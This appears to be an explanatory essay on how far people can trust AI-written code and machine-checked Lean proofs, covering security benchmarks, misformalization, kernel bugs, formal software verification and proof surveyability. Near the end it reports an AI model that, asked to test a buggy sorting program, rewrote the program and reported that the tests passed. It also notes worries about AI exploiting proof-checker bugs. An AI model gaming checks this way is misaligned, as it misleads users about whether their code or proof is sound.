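In one task, Kimi K3 had to write code that imports data from an uploaded file. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a fault they revealed. The finished program passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. It used a standard reader that creates whatever objects the uploaded file specifies, which an attacker can exploit. Two other agents used a safe version of the same reader, which gives the same result on a harmless file.

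Other benchmarks show the same pattern. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, attacks succeeded against around half of the correct programs in the BaxBench benchmark. In another, SusVibes, most of the agents' working solutions were insecure even when the request hinted at the danger. All these benchmarks concentrate on code where security matters, and Wu, Ge and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so the results don't show that three quarters of all AI-written programs are unsafe.

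These results also do not show that people write safer code than agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched changes submitted to public projects for suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code, and found them in 2.9 percent of the agents' changes and 4.6 percent of the human ones. The changes date from before August 2025, and a pattern search misses many security holes, including any that depend on who is allowed to see what.

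A non-expert who can't recognise a security hole can still ask for secure code. Wu, Ge and colleagues repeated the experiment with four agents, adding one sentence that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by 16 to 22 percentage points for three of the agents, to between 38 and 46 percent, but hardly rose for the fourth.

The reminder did little for holes that leak private data, which the agents had closed in fewer than 1 percent of the original attempts. Closing those holes requires a rule about who may see what, and the instructions did not contain one. The shop owner knows that rule better than any programmer. She can write down that only she may see customers' addresses, then log in as a shop assistant and check whether they are visible. This check would still miss holes that take technical skill to exploit.

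### What the next change will cost

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written code is harder to change. They removed functions from existing projects and had AI agents write them again. They kept the new versions that passed all the tests the human code had passed, then gave an agent the same follow-up task on both the human code and the rewritten code.

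The agents did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points. Standard measures of complexity mostly failed to explain the difference. Small changes in how the code handled errors and unusual inputs explained more of it, and the original tests had not detected these changes.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, had agents make three successive changes to a project. On the second and third changes, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when starting from their own earlier code than from the developers' code. But two thirds of the agents' own versions already failed tests for earlier changes. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all of those tests and the next task was not already solved.

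These results don't fully agree, since Patel and colleagues found a drawback even in code that had passed. Pan and colleagues used mostly small projects, with a median of 1,744 lines, and small programs may be easier to extend whatever their style. In both studies AI agents made the later changes, so neither measures the difficulty a human programmer would face.

Code quality seems to decline as agents keep extending a program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend their own programs through three to eight versions. In 77 percent of the runs, more of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. Asking for cleaner code improved the first version, but quality then declined just as fast as it did without the request.

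Results from real projects are less worrying. Kraishan followed accepted changes for 90 days and found that projects undid 11.5 percent of those written by people. The figure was similar or lower for four of the five coding agents, including 6.1 percent for OpenAI's Codex, but it was 14.5 percent for Devin. The agents probably got different tasks from the people, and 90 days is a short time in the life of a program.

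The result from Pan and colleagues suggests a precaution that takes no skill. When the shop owner asks for the discount for customers over 65, she can rerun all her old test orders along with the new ones.

### Comparing producers with a flawed test

A test that misjudges individual pieces of work can still rank the producers correctly. Suppose one freelancer writes correct programs for 60 of 100 tasks and another for 40, and the tests reject a quarter of the correct programs and pass 5 percent of the wrong ones. The first freelancer gets 47 passes (45 correct programs and 2 wrong ones) and the second gets 33 (30 and 3). Both scores are too low, but the better freelancer still ranks first. METR similarly does not regard its own findings as a reason to stop comparing models by benchmark scores.

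This works as long as the flaws affect everyone about equally. They favor a producer that has seen the solutions or happens to name things as the developers do. Small differences in score are also unreliable. The top five agents in the ranking that Yu and colleagues examined were within 2.4 points of each other, and under the stricter tests the leader dropped to fifth place. If every patch that passed the loosened tests of Aggarwal and Hu counted as correct, 28 of 30 agents would change rank, some by as many as ten places. The shop owner can reasonably ignore a lead of one or two points when she chooses an AI system for her next program.

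## Accepting a machine-checked proof

A mathematical proof covers every case, even if there are infinitely many, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody tries. Hardly anyone can judge a difficult proof by reading it, but software called a proof checker can verify it. Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians, is a proof assistant, which means that people or AI systems also write the theorems and proofs in it.

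A small theorem from Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, can show how this works: if x is at least −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0. The theorem as someone writes it in Lean's language is the formal statement. The proof is separate, and in outline it could go like this:

1. The expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1).
2. (x − 1)² is a square, so it is at least 0.
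3. x + 1 is at least 0, because x is at least −1.
4. The product of two numbers that are at least 0 is also at least 0.

A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, accepts or rejects each step of a proof. It applies a fixed set of logical rules and lets a proof use any theorem it has already accepted. It also allows axioms, which are assumptions that need no proof. Lean has three standard axioms, one of which lets a proof pick a member from any collection that isn't empty.

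The kernel needs much smaller steps than these four. The factoring alone takes many applications of rules such as a(b + c) = ab + ac. Usually a person or an AI system writes a short command, and other parts of Lean work out the small steps. Mistakes in those parts do no harm, because the kernel checks their output. If someone mistakenly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², the proof fails, because that expands to x³ + x² − x − 1.

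Nobody has to read a machine-checked proof for it to count. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that if the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter how the producer found the proof. Likewise, how someone finds the factors of RSA-896 doesn't affect whether they are correct.

Until recently, writing proofs in this form took enormous effort. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that formalizing the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Such proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

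So non-experts, and experts too, increasingly hear that a theorem is right because "the proof is checked in Lean". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained what to ask before believing this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. He has four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean gets through all of it without an error?
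3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a different one?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

### Reading the statement

Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n+b^n ≠ c^n`

In English, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. This is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be grammatical. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 fixes the statement.

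A formal statement that differs from the intended theorem is a misformalization. If the statement is false, the error will probably come to light because nobody can prove it. A misformalization that happens to be true is more dangerous. The mathematician Terence Tao describes one in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026). An AI tool had translated an inequality containing n^(3/2) into Lean. Lean rounds down when it divides one natural number by another, so 3/2 became 1 and the term became n. For n = 100, that is 100 instead of 1,000. Another AI system, AlphaProof, quickly proved the wrong inequality.

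Tao blamed himself for not reviewing the translation carefully enough, since it "looked" right. He suspects a person proving the inequality might have noticed that it was oddly easy. He expects the mistake would have surfaced once somebody tried to use the result in the rest of the project. That safeguard doesn't cover a project's final theorem, since nothing later depends on it.

Such mistakes are common in the collections of problems that developers use to measure how well AI proves theorems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) scanned about ten thousand problems in five of these collections with automatic tools, which reported 4,833 possible faults. Software could confirm 398 of them mechanically, for instance by finding a counterexample. Some of the 398 were vacuous theorems, which apply to nothing, such as a theorem about every number that is both below 3 and above 5. A person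 would have to check the remaining findings, so the number of broken problems is uncertain. Some faults came from Lean's conventions for arithmetic, under which 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers and anything divided by zero is 0. Correcting the problems raised some AI systems' scores and lowered others.

A mathematician who reads Lean can usually tell whether a short statement matches the intended theorem. As with any specification, no program can check this alone. A non-expert can help by trying small cases. For example, she can put zeros into Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem using only school arithmetic, although somebody has to tell her that Lean allows zeros there.

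The work grows quickly when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib, not counting any proof. A reader has to understand those lines to know what the statement means.

The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, about 5,600 of which contain definitions that affect the statement's meaning. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important definitions. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is correct. If a definition had left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have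 proved it. This argument is good but incomplete, because a definition that put too many groups on the list would make the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the formal statement is not meant to be the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers written by AI. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

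### Two proofs of one theorem

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may have little in common with the written one. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT their small theorem with a faulty proof, which used the wrong factors (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument as Lean code that compiles. ChatGPT instead returned a correct proof with the right factors. The theorem was true, so Lean accepted the new proof, but anyone who took this as a check of the written proof would have accepted a bad argument.

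They found a similar mismatch in real research. OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can blow up in finite time, and published a long paper with Lean code. One step in the paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker and cannot confirm the paper's version. For another step, the Lean code proves a different bound with a different argument.

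Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Despite the mismatch, a reader who only needs to know that solutions can blow up can rely on the formal proof, but a mathematician who wants to use the step with four derivatives has to check it herself or find somebody who can.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in written mathematics is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Particular cases can be much easier. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, it found the extra derivative in less than four minutes. But a search that found nothing would not show that the two proofs agree.

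### Compiling and comparing

Compiling the code requires no knowledge of mathematics, but it can require a very powerful computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, and his own machine soon ran out of memory trying to compile them. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. He had put the code in a sandbox, an area cut off from the rest of the computer, because a program written by somebody else's AI could in theory delete all his files.

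A non-expert without such a machine can rely on other people's reports. Several people who don't know each other can easily compile the same files, and they would have no obvious reason to all report the same false result.

Code that compiles can still prove the wrong thing. Suppose a library defines "prime number" so that no number is prime. Any theorem that begins "every prime number" is then easy to prove, and its statement still looks correct. A producer could also add the desired theorem to the axioms and then prove it in one step.

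A tool called Comparator guards against both tricks. Someone first writes a short "challenge" file that gives the intended statement using only Mathlib's definitions, with a placeholder for the proof. Comparator then checks that the producer's code proves the same statement, using the same definitions and no unauthorised axioms. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Buzzard recommends this tool, along with a stricter "paranoid" mode that also guards against kernel bugs. Anyone who can type a command can run Comparator, but the challenge file has to be written by someone who knows what the theorem should be.

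### A false proof that passed

The kernel is itself a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 a bug caused it to accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the numbers are 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody had found an exception.

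Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives the history in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced with AI help. It contained no placeholders, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", the statement that can never be true. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same method could have "proved" any theorem. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after the report.

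The kernel mishandled definitions that sit inside other definitions. For these it generates an auxiliary definition and checks that. Any part of the original that the auxiliary definition didn't use was dropped before the kernel checked it, so that part could contain a nonsensical expression. The part of Lean that people normally type into would have caught the expression, but a program can bypass it and send definitions directly to the kernel.

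Lean users could also run nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did check the place that the kernel did not. But a copy that was a week out of date had a different bug, absent from the current copy, and accepted the expression hidden in the false proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI had seen the public report of the nanoda bug.

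A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel, because its author had modelled that part on the official code. As with the programs that Ron and colleagues tested, a second checker helps only where it differs from the first. A specialist at OpenAI then used AI to search the kernel and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a very short false proof of the theorem that every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 accepted. The next version fixed the bug that made this possible.

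### Checkers with a proof of their own

After the July bug, several people decided that Lean needed a checker that was proven impossible to fool. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes setting out to build one in *Riemann con leche* (2026). AI had become very good at finding bugs, and people worried that an AI system might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not yet seen an AI system do this without being told to.

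The resulting checker was con-leche. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Claude, under Breitner's close supervision, wrote both the checker and a proof that whatever it accepts can be interpreted in ordinary set theory. If con-leche accepted a proof of "False", set theory itself would contain a contradiction. Almost no mathematician expects that, and it would be a much bigger problem for them than a flaw in Lean.

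Some risk remains because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the guarantee partly depends on the program whose bugs it was supposed to make harmless. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a fault. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, as con-ron, and then used another tool to prove that the translation follows con-leche's method. A fault in Lean's software is unlikely to occur in Rust's as well, so a proof that passes both checkers is very well protected.

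Since October, users have been able to run a finished proof through the official kernel and four others with one command. A non-expert can therefore check for kernel bugs, although some of the world's few specialists had to build the kernels.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest public trial of this approach began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. If this is true, the count of primes up to any size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

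Alpöge published the proof as 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines, with no paper. He decided against releasing a prose version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

People had much less to read to check the statement. Mathlib already contained a one-line version of the Riemann hypothesis that other mathematicians had written and examined. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause. One clause excludes the zeros at the negative even numbers. Without that clause the statement would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part is not ½.

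Another clause excludes the number 1, where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there, about −0.977. An early version lacked this clause, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the assigned value had been 0, 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, making the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis trivially false. The assigned value is not 0, so the clause makes no difference.

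The release also proves the hypothesis for a family of similar functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Those statements come from Alpöge's own files, so fewer people had reviewed them beforehand. Two of them apply only to zeros with a real part greater than 0. Writing "at least 0" instead, a slip like writing "65 or over" for "over 65", would have made them false, because some of these functions have zeros whose real part is exactly 0.

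Volunteers found another way to test the statement. They combined Alpöge's proof with an older formal proof to derive Robin's inequality, a rule about the sum of a number's divisors that is known to hold if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The inequality doesn't involve the zeta function, so far more people can read it. Comparator accepted the combined proof.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran most of the mechanical checks within a day, using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists these results as of late evening on 20 November, in universal time:

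| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms used | Only Lean's three standard ones |
| Compare the Mathlib files used with the official ones | Identical |
| Compare the theorems with the intended statements (con-leche) | All five match |
| Lean's kernel, file by file | Accepted |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted, five files only after he raised a limit on the number of steps |
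| nanoda, whole proof | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, whole proof | Accepted in a little over 3 minutes |
| Lean's kernel, whole proof in one piece | Still running |
| Comparator, from start to finish | Still running |

Using several checkers mattered here. Sutherland compiled the files with Lean 4.33.1, as the release required, but that version still had the bug from the Trail of Bits example, so its acceptance alone would have left room for doubt. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with the newest Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they could not handle one type of definition in it, though a more recent copy of con-leche could.

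A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof and answered yes to Buzzard's first three questions. On kernel bugs, it listed the checkers that had accepted the proof, including con-ron. By then dozens of people had compiled the code. The communities also listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the whole proof in a single run, but according to Maier, that run had produced no result by the next morning. The discrepancy is minor because the kernel had already accepted every file separately.

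The remaining doubt shrank further on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who had already checked the original independently, checked the compact edition on 26 November. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Comparator confirmed the five statements and that all six kernels accepted the proof: two versions of Lean's own, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The run took five hours. His computers did not allow a sandbox, but Sutherland's runs inside one gave the same result.

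The two editions use different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland notes that nobody has formally checked that all the underlying definitions are equivalent. The short proof therefore may not confirm the long one in every detail, but it still establishes the Riemann hypothesis by itself.

Anyone can repeat the mechanical checks on the original with the files and commands that Sutherland published. The quickest check takes under four minutes on a machine with 64 processor threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory, and the person running it doesn't need to know what a zeta function is. But they still have to trust the mathematicians who read the one-line statement about what it means. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof, and its rules also require that mathematicians understand the proof itself, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof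 is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026).

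## Proving that software meets its specification

Proof assistants can check proofs about programs as well as proofs about numbers. Suppose the shop owner wants to be certain that her discount program never charges more than the listed prices. She could run a million test orders, or somebody could prove it for all orders at once:

1. The program multiplies the order's total by 1, 0.9, 0.95 or 0.855, depending on which discounts apply.
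2. None of these numbers is greater than 1.
3. If a total is at least zero, multiplying it by one of these numbers never makes it larger.

The theorem covers every order with a total of at least zero, but not refunds. Suppose a loyalty customer returns goods listed at €100, for which she paid €85.50, and the till enters the return as −€100. Because −€100 isn't "€100 or more", the program applies only the loyalty discount and refunds €95. The bug costs the shop €9.50, even though the theorem is true.

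The guarantee also depends on things outside the program. The chip has to multiply correctly, and the till has to pass on the right total. The compiler has to correctly translate the code people write into instructions for the chip. Any library the program uses, meaning ready-made code by other people, has to work as assumed in the proof.

### From one kernel to 123 libraries

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4, the core (or kernel) of an operating system, always follows its specification. This kind of kernel is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 lines of code, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The team assumed that the compiler and the hardware were correct. It also assumed, without verifying them, that another 1,200 lines that start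 the system up and 600 lines written in the chip's own instructions were correct.

The proof took about 20 person-years, or about 25 if one counts design, programming and exploratory work. Hardly any client could pay for that.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in proving that software meets its specification, showed that such proofs had become much cheaper to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs are 900 times as long in total as the seL4 proof.

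The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for inputs that crash software. Small test programs pass each input to a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes what Claude proved about 239 of these entry points. For a library that opens picture files, the theorem would be:

*For every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program, running on a model of a RISC-V chip and of the Linux operating system, exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.*

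The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. A lay user can infer that no picture file below that size, even a malicious one, will crash the library or corrupt its memory, as long as the file is passed to the library the same way the test program passes it.

She can't infer from the theorem that the picture will look right, because a library that ignored every file and exited normally would also satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover functions that the test program never uses. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the theorem is about the fixed version, and an older copy still has the bug. Her phone or laptop probably has a different type of chip, so it runs a different translation of the same code. Most memory errors in the original code would show up in both translations, so the proof is still good evidence about her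 copy, though not a proof.

Comparing the libraries with seL4 exaggerates the fall in cost, because the seL4 specification describes everything the kernel should do, while the libraries only had to avoid crashing. But non-experts can understand the claim that a library doesn't crash, and because that claim is the same for every library, nobody has to write a separate specification for each one.

Since Claude's proofs are about compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler being right. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar proof about a complete program for x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V chips but much more widely used.

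### Bugs in a verified compiler

Verified software can still fail. CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C, much of which has a machine-checked proof. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) applied differential testing to CompCert and other compilers. They used a tool called Csmith to write random C programs, then compared several compilers' translations of them. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result, so compilers seem to suit this method better than the missile-defence programs did.

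One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a number that is always 0 or 1, and the code CompCert produced wrongly evaluated this as false. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, an unproved part that processes the source code before the proved parts do. Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC chip. The model didn't limit the size of numbers inside instructions, so CompCert produced instructions with numbers too large for the chip. Another program caught these before they could do any harm.

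A compiler's middle part rewrites programs to make them faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs in this part of every compiler they tested except CompCert, whose middle part had a proof of correctness. By early 2011, after about six years of computing time, they could no longer make CompCert's newest version produce wrong code. Its main developer had by then extended the proof to some of the places where they had found bugs. Regehr, one of the team, later pointed out that confidence in CompCert still depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the chip are right.

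### Bugs at the border of the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers and keeps their copies of some data in agreement, following rules known as a protocol. Protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly. The team spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified ones and found none. It did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

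| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before it had finished writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tool reported success for any program at all if the proving software had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the same request to take effect twice |

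Many of the 11 bugs came from a wrong assumption about the environment the software ran in. Chapar's protocol needs a reliable network, but Chapar sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. If an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one. Verdi's proof did not cover memory use, and a function generated from its verified code ran out of memory and crashed when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

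IronFleet guarded against repeated requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the guard by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about this gap and did not consider it a bug, because they had never meant to promise that each request would take effect only once. Users might still consider it a bug, since it could let a payment go through twice.

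For comparison, the team looked at a year of bug reports from four widely used distributed systems without proofs. All four had protocol bugs, 12 in total. These systems are much larger than the verified ones and have many more users who report problems, so the totals can't be compared directly. The proportions in the table are also uncertain because they come from only three verified systems and 16 bugs.

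### Two cases from 2026

AI agents recently wrote lean-zip, a program in Lean that compresses files, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that for any data under 1 gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing gives back the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that the code would not look verified, and had Claude attack it. In more than 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code.

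It did find two bugs outside that code. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and lean-zip would crash trying to reserve that much memory. Nobody had proved any theorems about the part of lean-zip that reads this label. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program needs to run. If the labelled size was the largest that a 64-bit number can express, the runtime added 24 to it, and the total passed the limit and wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes for data that could be far longer. This bug affected every version of Lean at the time.

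In the other case, the bug was in a part that the developers had announced as verified. SP1 Hypercube produces evidence that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V chip, so other people don't have to rerun it. In October 2025, its developers announced that they and a partner had used Lean to verify the correctness of its entire core. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a mistake in an instruction that jumps to another place in a program. The chip should add two numbers and, if the sum is odd, subtract 1. SP1 left out the subtraction. For 1,000 and 5, the program should continue at 1,004, but SP1 got 1,005 and rejected the jump.

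The theorem about this instruction applied only if the sum was a multiple of 4. Such a sum is never odd, so the missing step made no difference, just as the refund bug makes no difference to a theorem about totals of zero or more. According to a comment in the code, the condition could be proved from a newer version of SP1.

A standard set of tests for RISC-V chips revealed SP1's mistake. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests, failing one because of the mistake and the other because it had never included the instruction being tested. Gunton thinks the practical harm may be small because compilers almost never produce odd sums, but a buyer who had read only the announcement would not have known about the condition.

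### Is a proof a cheap signal?

Some people expect proofs to let almost anyone safely accept AI-written code. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, because the proof checker would reject any invalid proof. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can make verification faster, cheaper and easier for non-experts.

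Others worry that a proof may not be about the program people actually use. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* discusses the hope that a check that runs on a laptop could replace reading an AI's work. It gives the example of an early version of Google's Gemini, which was supposed to write tests for a sorting program with a deliberate mistake. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, ran its tests on the new version and reported that they passed. An AI could likewise prove a theorem about a simplified copy of a program, leaving the original unchecked. The essay also points out that describing more of the program's surroundings, such as the compiler or the chip, makes the theorem longer, which gives people more to review.

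Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had Claude formalize some of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They welcome the result but note that finding bugs this way does not show that the remaining code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also very optimistic about proofs but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the term to mean so many different things.

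Months of searching and millions of test runs found very little wrong with the proved parts, as the optimists would expect. Nearly all the bugs that did turn up involved a missing specification, an unproved part or a false belief about the software's surroundings, which fits the view of those who stress the assumptions. IronFleet's faulty tool is a particular problem for the optimists, because anyone who relied on the tool's report of success would have accepted a program with no valid proof.

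How much expertise a buyer needs depends a good deal on whether other people share her assumptions. Each of the three distributed systems had its own code for the network and the disk, so somebody had to examine each one separately. The 123 libraries share a simple claim and a model of their surroundings, so a single expert review of both helps the users of every library. The discount rules are specific to the owner's shop, so somebody would have to write and review a formal specification just for her.

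### What a buyer should ask for

Suppose the freelancer tells the owner that the discount program is formally verified. She can ask him for three things in writing, which include what Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, call "the fine print":

- **The claim in plain language, with every condition.** He might write that for every order from €0 to €10,000, the program gives the price that her three rules require. She can then ask what happens with refunds.
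- **The assumptions.** These might include a correct compiler, a correct Lean runtime and a till that sends each order exactly once.
- **The parts without a proof.** The code that reads barcodes, stores the day's sales or prints receipts probably belongs here.

She can test some of the assumptions and unproved parts herself. Crashes, repeated messages and oversized data trigger many of the bugs in the distributed systems, so she can switch off the till during a sale, send the same order twice and enter an extremely large one.

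She can also test the verification by asking the freelancer to change "€100 or more" to "more than €100" in the program, leave the specification as it is, and run the check again while she watches. The check should now fail. If it still passes, the specification may not cover that rule, the check may be running on a different copy of the program, or the tool may be broken. She can send the program back without knowing which of these is the cause.

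## Machine-checked proofs that nobody understands

A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true even if nobody, including the person who published the proof, can say why. Levent Alpöge was close to this position when he released his Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because he had not yet mastered large parts of it.

People who only need to know whether the hypothesis is true lose little if nobody understands the proof. Likewise, the shop owner can charge the right prices without knowing how her program calculates them. But a programmer who has to add a discount does need to know how the program works. Mathematicians usually read a proof as that programmer would read the code, to find something they can build on.

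### A proof that only a computer could finish

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England and noticed that four colours were enough to keep neighbours distinct. Nobody knew whether four were enough for every flat map until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, outlines how the argument begins:

1. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them.
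2. If three regions meet at every corner, a map with F regions (counting the area outside) has on average 6 − 12/F sides per region. With 12 regions, the average is 5. It is always below 6, so some region has at most five sides.
3. Suppose that region has three sides. Erase one of them, which merges the region with a neighbour. The new map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. Now put the side back. The region's three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the region, so the map didn't need five colours after all.

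Regions with four sides take a little more work, and regions with five sides are the hard case. Alfred Kempe published a solution in 1879 that swapped colours in parts of the map, and nobody noticed for about ten years that one swap can spoil another. Later mathematicians replaced the single five-sided region with larger groups of regions for which Kempe's method works. They then had to show that every map contains at least one of these groups.

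Cook's *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* reports that Appel and Haken's computer checked 1,834 groups. A simpler proof from 1995 needs only 633, but 137 of those involve about 20 million cases each, or about 2.7 billion in total, which is too many for anyone to read. For years, rumours circulated that someone had found a mistake. Gonthier points out that running the program again didn't help much, because a second run repeats any mistake the programmer made.

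The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer had changed what a proof is. In his view, people must be able to survey a proof, meaning go through the whole argument themselves. Nobody could do this for the proof of the four-colour theorem, so anyone who accepted the theorem was relying partly on an experiment with a machine. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how philosophers then argued over the boundary between proof and experiment.

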